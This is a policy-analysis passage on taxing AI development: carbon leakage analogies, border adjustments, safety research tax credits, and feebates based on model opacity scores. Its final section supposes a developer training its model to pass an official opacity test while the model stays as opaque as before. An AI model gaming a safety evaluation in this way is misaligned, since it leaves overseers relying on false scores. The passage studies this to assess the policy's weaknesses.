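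### What carbon prices did to factories

A developer could move the taxed work to another country instead of changing its methods. Economists call this leakage. In climate policy, they measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. If a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes and foreign factories emit 14 tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 14 per cent.

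That is also the average forecast. In 2014 the economists Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 modelling studies, which mostly predicted leakage of between 5 and 25 per cent. Studies of actual leakage have often found less. In 2019, for example, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had moved manufacturing emissions abroad. Permits were cheap in the years they studied, however, and factories thought to be at risk of leaving received many of them free. But Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, imported about 8 per cent more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without them.

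AI training is in some ways easier to move than a steelworks, because a finished model can be sent across a border over the internet in hours, while steel is heavy and customers may want it from nearby. If a training run costs $1 billion and a 10 per cent tax adds $100 million, a company that can use a foreign data centre for an extra $40 million will train there instead. In the short run it may not find one, because enormous clusters of chips and the power to run them are scarce, and export rules limit where American chips can go. Companies have much more freedom in choosing where to build their next data centre. Faivre and Cen expect that taxes on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction.

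Whether relocation matters depends on the harm. If Virginia taxes data centres to relieve its grid and one moves to another state, Virginia's residents still get the relief, though the move may strain the other state's grid. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous to Virginians if its developer trains it overseas. For risks like that, relocation cancels the benefit of the tax and puts the work out of reach of the government's inspectors.

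### Taxing models at the border

A border adjustment charges imports as if the tax had applied to them where they were made. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied one to steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other goods. Importers owe a charge for the carbon emitted in production, minus any carbon price the manufacturer has already paid. If an importer cannot supply verified figures, officials use default values. In the studies that Branger and Quirion combined, border adjustments reduced average leakage from 14 to 6 per cent.

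The equivalent for AI would be a tax on models sold in a country, based on the computing used to train them, wherever the training took place. Because a model can be sold in many countries, each would need to charge only its share of the tax. If the full tax on a model is $500 million and one country provides 20 per cent of the model's revenue, that country could collect $100 million. To determine how much computing was used, it would have to trust a foreign company's logs or use a default value, as the American ozone tax did for imported goods. An open-weight model that people download for free would produce no revenue on which to base each country's share.

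Companies could also avoid a tax by changing where they sell their products instead of improving them. When California began charging for the carbon in imported electricity, regulators worried that suppliers would send the state their existing clean power and sell their coal power to neighbouring states. If only one country taxed opacity, an AI company could likewise sell an interpretable model there and an opaque one everywhere else. Customers in that country would get a model that was easier to check, but a disaster caused by the opaque model could still harm them.

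A tax based on where companies train models covers models they keep for their own research, but it puts domestic developers at a disadvantage, and they can escape it by moving abroad. A tax based on where companies sell models treats domestic and foreign models equally in the home market and exempts exports. Developers can escape it only by giving up that market, since they cannot move their customers. However, it misses models that nobody sells, and it can start a trade dispute.

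### Canada's retreat

Digital services taxes have led to such disputes. They apply to sales wherever the company is based, but most of the companies large enough to owe them are American. In 2020 the United States responded to France's tax by announcing tariffs of 25 per cent on $1.3 billion of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics. It suspended them before they took effect, and later did the same with tariffs on goods from six other countries.

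Canada agreed to drop its digital tax in 2025 under American pressure. The tax was 3 per cent of large companies' revenue from Canadian users, backdated to 2022, with the first payments due on 30 June. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks because of it. Two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. That August, Trump threatened countries that kept digital taxes with new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. The chip restrictions would be especially serious for a country that wanted its own AI industry.

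Not every country has backed down. Britain, for example, has kept its 2 per cent tax. A country with a large market, or several countries acting together, would also be harder to threaten than Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States. Still, a government planning a tax on AI sales should include possible tariffs in its cost. If the tax would raise $500 million and the tariffs would cost exporters $2 billion, the reduction in harm would have to be worth a great deal to justify the tax.

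The United States, by contrast, could tax its own leading developers without much fear of retaliation, but it also has the most to lose if they move or fall behind.

### The competitiveness objection

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the United States should not take that risk. It says that AI is a foundation for other inventions and already helps with medical research, translation and engineering, so a tax on computing would raise the cost of all these uses and harm American productivity, innovation and competitiveness. It quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who wrote that such a tax "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". The foundation prefers to keep the tax system flexible and, if the government eventually needs to tax AI, to tax services bought by final consumers.

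That preference has a sound economic basis. A tax on something businesses use in production pushes them toward more expensive methods, while a tax on final consumers leaves their methods alone. But this reasoning assumes that businesses' choices don't harm outsiders in ways the businesses fail to account for. If one way of building AI is more dangerous than another, the purpose of the tax is to change how businesses build it. Reason Foundation describes a carbon tax as working the same way, by leading manufacturers to use cleaner energy. A tax on final consumers would also miss business use and, like a token tax, would miss models that developers keep for themselves.

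AI's benefits to outsiders are a better argument against taxing it. If a unit of AI use does $3 of harm to other people but also brings them $2 of benefits, such as discoveries that anyone can copy, the right corrective tax is $1. If the benefits are $4, the government should instead pay a $1 subsidy. This weakens the case for taxing all AI but affects a targeted tax much less. If an opaque and an interpretable model bring outsiders the same $4 of benefits, and the opaque one does $3 more harm, the difference in tax should still be $3. The objection does apply if the interpretable model is less capable, because outsiders then get fewer benefits from it.

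The fear of falling behind depends on the size of the tax. If a tax led American developers to train with 10 per cent less computing, and methods became six times as efficient each year, developers would make up the difference in about three weeks. It might take somewhat longer, since they also need computing to discover those methods. According to Faisal, Anthropic chose a longer delay in late November 2026, when it postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI improving itself.

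A modest tax on leading developers would therefore probably not make the United States lose its position in AI, but it may not change which models they build. Where the safer design costs billions, a tax large enough to change developers' choice would make the competitiveness objection serious, especially if a foreign rival could keep the more dangerous design and pay no tax. Faivre and Cen favour taxing AI but count lost innovation and competitiveness among its real drawbacks.

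## Tax credits and refunds for safer systems

A government that worries about competitiveness could reward the safer design instead of taxing the riskier one. Suppose a developer would earn $100 million from an opaque model and $90 million from an interpretable one. A $12 million tax on opaque models would reduce the first figure to $88 million, while a $12 million credit for interpretable models would raise the second to $102 million. Either policy creates a $12 million tax differential and makes the interpretable model $2 million more profitable than the opaque one, so the developer switches.

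If ten such developers switch to the interpretable design, the tax raises nothing, while the credit costs the government $120 million a year. The government also pays the credit to any developer that would have chosen the interpretable design without it.

A credit also leads to more AI than a tax does. A company whose interpretable model would lose $5 million a year stays out of the market under the tax, but enters under the credit because it would make $7 million. A company that earns $8 million from an opaque model and can build only opaque models shuts down under the tax but stays in business under the credit. If the extra AI does outsiders more harm than good, it offsets part of the gain from companies switching to interpretable models.

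### Eyal and Arbel's package

Eyal and Arbel rely mainly on rewards and keep penalties for companies that fail. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki explains in a review that companies would get tax credits or faster write-offs for safety spending that officials can verify, such as alignment research, tests against attackers and interpretability tools. The proposal is modelled on the American tax credit for "orphan" drugs, which treat diseases too rare to be profitable. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. Arbel thinks AI companies need the same incentive. OpenAI promised its safety team 20 per cent of its computing power and, by Arbel's account, gave it 1 or 2 per cent.

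Buyers of AI systems that meet a safety standard would get a credit too, perhaps 10 per cent of the price of each token. The credit would reach foreign developers, because it depends on where the customer is. It might not change many buyers' choices, though, since customers on OpenRouter often kept using closed models that cost several times as much as open ones. If Americans spent $50 billion a year on certified systems, the credit would cost $5 billion, much of it for purchases they would have made anyway.

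Companies that took preventable risks would pay a surcharge, and the money would fund independent safety research. If a company received tax benefits and its system later failed badly, the government would take those benefits back, which tax lawyers call recapture. A developer that had claimed $30 million in credits would have $30 million more to lose from a disaster. But recapture has the same weakness as a tax on realised harm, because an optimistic developer does not expect to repay. It also has no effect on a developer that never claimed a credit.

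Eyal and Arbel admit that there are no widely accepted measures of safety and that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge companies' claims. They would start with broad categories of spending and refine them later. In the version published in 2026, *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that tax incentives can reward safety research "without making capability research unprofitable". That approach makes the plan easier to pass but leaves the rewards for riskier work as large as before.

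### A 25 per cent credit for safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a simpler credit. According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), the group took the proposal to Republicans in March 2025, hoping to get it into that year's budget reconciliation act. Congress did not include the credit in the act.

The credit would equal 25 per cent of a developer's spending on eight kinds of research:

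- alignment with human values
- transparency, including interpretability
- security against attacks and unauthorised access
- robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- governance and risk management
- data privacy
- fairness
- collaboration between people and AI

The developer would also have to spend more than it had the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* recommends that the credit expire after ten years unless Congress renews it.

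The group's worked example is a fictional company called Matrix, with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, calls a quarter of that research spending, $10 million, the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, which confuses a credit with an exemption. A $10 million credit cuts Matrix's tax by $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income from the 21 per cent federal corporate tax cuts it by only $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of what the research cost.

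Haykel says that requiring a company to exceed last year's spending ensures that the credit rewards new research. But the example applies the 25 per cent to all $40 million, not just the increase. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, the government would pay $10 million for $1 million of extra research, whereas Matrix would get nothing if it had spent $41 million. A small change in spending can therefore decide whether a company gets the whole credit, and a company could exploit this by moving a few invoices from one year to the next.

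A credit on the increase alone would pay Matrix $250,000 for that extra $1 million. This wastes less money but weakens the incentive, because every dollar Matrix adds this year raises the amount it has to exceed next year.

### Whether labs would have done the research anyway

Evidence from ordinary research credits suggests that a credit aimed at the largest AI companies may have little effect. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) used records of business research and tax relief from 19 countries between 2000 and 2021. It examined how research spending changed when a country made its tax relief more or less generous for companies of a given size and industry. On average, a dollar of relief was associated with about 60 cents of extra research spending. Small and medium-sized companies that did relatively little research responded strongly, but large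 companies that did a lot of research, as the leading AI labs do, hardly responded at all.

Matrix's $10 million credit would produce $6 million of extra research at the average rate, but almost none at the rate for large, research-heavy companies.

Other studies are more favourable. Rao and Simcoe, in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, cite two reviews that estimate that credits produce about a dollar of extra research for each dollar of lost tax. They also point out that a credit can be worthwhile even if it produces less research than that. If a $10 project is worth $4 to the company and $20 to society, a $6 subsidy is a good use of public money.

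A safety credit could also work by changing what a lab researches, even if its total research doesn't increase. Rao and Simcoe report some evidence that American companies favour the kinds of research that qualify for credits. If a lab moved $20 million from product research to safety, Appelt and colleagues' totals would not show the change. However, a lab that merely relabelled $20 million of product research, as some Chinese manufacturers did with office costs, would report the same figures as a lab that moved the money.

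The supply of researchers may be another limit. If only a few hundred people can do advanced interpretability research, labs may respond to a credit by bidding up their pay. Rao and Simcoe cite a 1998 study that suggested this had happened with government support for research in general. Higher pay would eventually attract more people to the field, but training them takes years.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

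Arbel concedes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and that models' scores on many safety tests rise with their general ability. Arbel replies that labs already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. That is reasonable, but a lab would not need an elaborate scheme, because much ordinary engineering honestly fits the eight categories.

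Subsidising the more careful company can also backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) models a race in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer often made the outcome safer if that developer was much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often made it more dangerous if the developer was only somewhat more so. The subsidy lowers the price of computing, which a developer can use for either safety or performance. A credit restricted to safety research should carry less of this risk, unless the developer cuts its own safety budget and spends the savings on performance.

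### Credits for companies that owe no tax

An ordinary credit only reduces the tax a company owes, so a loss-making lab has to save it for a later year. Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, tracked how companies used the research credits and deductions they earned between 2012 and 2016. Companies used only about 56 per cent of the value of their credits in the year they claimed them. Credits and deductions together entitled the average company to 41 cents of tax benefits per dollar of research. Small, young, loss-making companies got benefits worth only 23 cents per dollar, because they had to wait so long to use them.

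American companies must use up old losses and credits before new ones, so a lab with years of losses may wait a long time to use a new credit. If it waits eight years to use a $10 million credit, and each year of delay reduces the credit's value by 4 per cent, the credit is worth about $7.2 million today. An unused credit expires after 20 years.

Haykel suggests that loss-making developers could get either a refundable credit, which the government pays in cash, or a credit they can sell to a profitable company. Pecoraro and colleagues found that refunds would improve incentives most for small, young companies, but that larger loss-making companies hold most of the unused credits and could receive most of the money. That may be acceptable for a safety credit, which is meant to influence the large loss-making labs.

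### Carbon credits without a monitoring plan

Even a simple condition on a tax credit can go unenforced. The United States gives companies a credit for storing carbon dioxide underground, provided the Environmental Protection Agency has approved their plan for monitoring it. In a letter to a senator, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2020) reported that ten taxpayers had claimed nearly all of the roughly $1 billion in credits since 2010, including $893.9 million, or 87 per cent of the total, without an approved plan. The carbon may have stayed underground, but the agency had not approved a way to check.

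The approved plans were on the environmental agency's website, so checking a claim would have taken minutes. But neither the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) manual nor the tax form's instructions included a step for examiners to contact the agency. By early 2020 the IRS had disallowed about $531 million of the claims.

Only a few large companies would claim an AI credit, and some of its conditions, such as having a public safety plan, would be easy to check. It would be much harder to check whether a project counts as safety research, so the tax authority could reject any claim without a certificate from an agency with AI expertise. This would not necessarily deter companies, since Appelt and colleagues found that more companies claimed research relief where an innovation agency helped to run it.

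### A feebate for three AI systems

A feebate avoids the cost of a credit by charging developers whose products score badly and paying the money to developers whose products score well. Suppose three AI systems have equal sales, and their opacity scores are 20, 50 and 80, with higher scores meaning more opaque. The government charges a developer $1 million for each point above the average of 50 and pays $1 million for each point below it.

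| System | Opacity score | Points from the average | Fee or rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 below | Receives $30 million |
| B | 50 | 0 | Nothing |
| C | 80 | 30 above | Pays $30 million |

The fee and the rebate cancel out, so the government neither gains nor loses money. The differential between A and C is $60 million. A tax of $1 million a point would create the same differential, but the three developers would pay $150 million in total.

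### Sweden's refunded charge

In 1992 Sweden began charging large combustion plants for the nitrogen oxides they emit and returning nearly all the money to them in proportion to the energy they produce. The charge was initially 40 kronor a kilogram. If two plants produce the same amount of energy but one emits 300 tonnes and the other 100, they pay 12 million and 4 million kronor. Each gets back about 8 million, so the dirtier plant loses about 4 million kronor and the cleaner one gains about the same amount.

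Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2009) report in *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* that NOx emissions per unit of energy fell by 40 per cent in three years and had halved by 2007. Plants already had individual emission limits, but most went well below them after the charge began. Total emissions stayed about level, because the government extended the charge from about 200 plants to 400 and the energy they produced rose by 77 per cent.

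The refund made a high rate politically possible. France's charge on the same pollutants was about 1 per cent as high, did not require continuous monitoring and had no measured effect. In Sweden, about a third of the early reductions cost almost nothing, because operators could adjust their boilers once instruments showed them their emissions. According to the Swedish EPA's *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*, accredited laboratories check those instruments at least once a year.

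A refund based on output also encourages firms to produce more. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner estimate the resulting waste at only about 3 per cent of the scheme's total cost, but that scheme based refunds on energy, which is hard to fake. If an AI feebate paid refunds per token, a developer with a good score could profit by generating text that nobody wanted, so revenue would be a safer basis for refunds.

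The Swedish design also needs many small participants. In Sweden, no owner ever produced more than 12 per cent of the energy. With only three AI developers, the incentive is weaker. If C cuts its score from 80 to 50, the average falls to 40 and C now pays $10 million. C saves only $20 million for a 30-point improvement, because that improvement also lowered the average it is measured against. In general, a developer with a third of the market has two-thirds of the full incentive to improve.

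C's improvement also costs its rivals money. A's rebate falls to $20 million, and B has to pay $10 million even though its model hasn't changed. A would therefore lose $10 million by publishing a method that helped C. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner identify the same problem among Swedish plants. This disincentive to publish would be worse in interpretability research, where one lab's discovery could help all the others, so a feebate might need a publication rule like the one in the 25 per cent credit.

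### France's car feebate

The government could restore the full incentive by fixing the dividing line at 50 in advance. C would then save the whole $30 million by improving. But A would still receive $30 million and nobody would pay fees, so the government would have to cover that payment.

France lost money when it combined rebates for low-emission cars with taxes on high-emission ones. From the start of 2008, buyers of new cars got up to €1,000 for low carbon dioxide emissions (€5,000 for electric cars) or paid up to €2,600 for high ones, with the amounts set by fixed emissions thresholds. The government expected to break even, but *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation* (D'Haultfoeuille, Givord and Boutin, 2011) reports that the scheme lost €285 million in its first year because so many people chose cars with rebates. According to ICCT, losses averaged about €300 million a year for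 three years, partly because manufacturers took advantage of the thresholds, and the finances stabilised after the government adjusted the rates.

Cars emitting 101 to 120 grams per kilometre rose from about a fifth of sales to nearly half. Average emissions fell only about 5 per cent below their earlier trend, since many buyers had moved from a car just above 120 grams to one just below. The rebates also raised total sales by an estimated 13 per cent. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues calculated the short-run effect on emissions for each quarter:

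| Cause | Change in carbon dioxide, thousand tonnes |
|---|---|
| Cleaner mix of new cars | −80 |
| More driving | +17 |
| Manufacturing the extra cars | +232 |
| Total | +168 |

Overall, emissions rose by 1.2 per cent. This estimate excludes any later redesign by manufacturers, who had only about two months' notice. An OECD paper, *Les politiques de taxes environmentales sont-elles utiles ?* (2021), estimated instead that the first year's feebate would cut emissions by 4.8 million tonnes over the cars' lifetimes, but found that other effects, such as local air pollution and lost revenue, outweighed that benefit.

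Generous rebates for safer AI systems could raise total harm by increasing use. If they reduced the harm from each use by 5 per cent but increased use by 13 per cent, total harm would rise by about 7 per cent. A stricter dividing line between rebates and fees would limit the growth in use, because fewer systems would qualify for rebates and more would be subject to fees.

### If the scores are wrong

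Suppose C trains its model to do well on the official test, and its score falls from 80 to 20 although the model is as opaque as ever. The average falls to 30. A and C now receive $10 million each, and B pays $20 million even though its own score hasn't changed. Fees and rebates still cancel, so the error doesn't show up in the government's accounts. With a tax of $1 million a point instead, C's false score would cost the government $60 million, but B would owe the same as before.

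B's loss gives it a strong reason to challenge C's score. A developer's cheating under a feebate costs its rivals money, whereas car buyers mostly gained from false fuel ratings. But to prove the score was false, B would need evidence about C's model that C would want to keep secret, so B would probably have to ask an independent assessor to investigate.

An honest mistake in one developer's score also changes what the others pay or receive. If an assessor wrongly gives B a score of 60 instead of 50, B has to pay $6.7 million, C's fee falls by $3.3 million and A's rebate rises by the same amount. To correct the mistake later, the government would have to collect money from both A and C. Sweden allows corrections to charges and refunds for up to six years. Under an AI feebate, the government could hold back part of each rebate until the appeal period ended, but the delay would be hardest on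 small developers that needed the cash.
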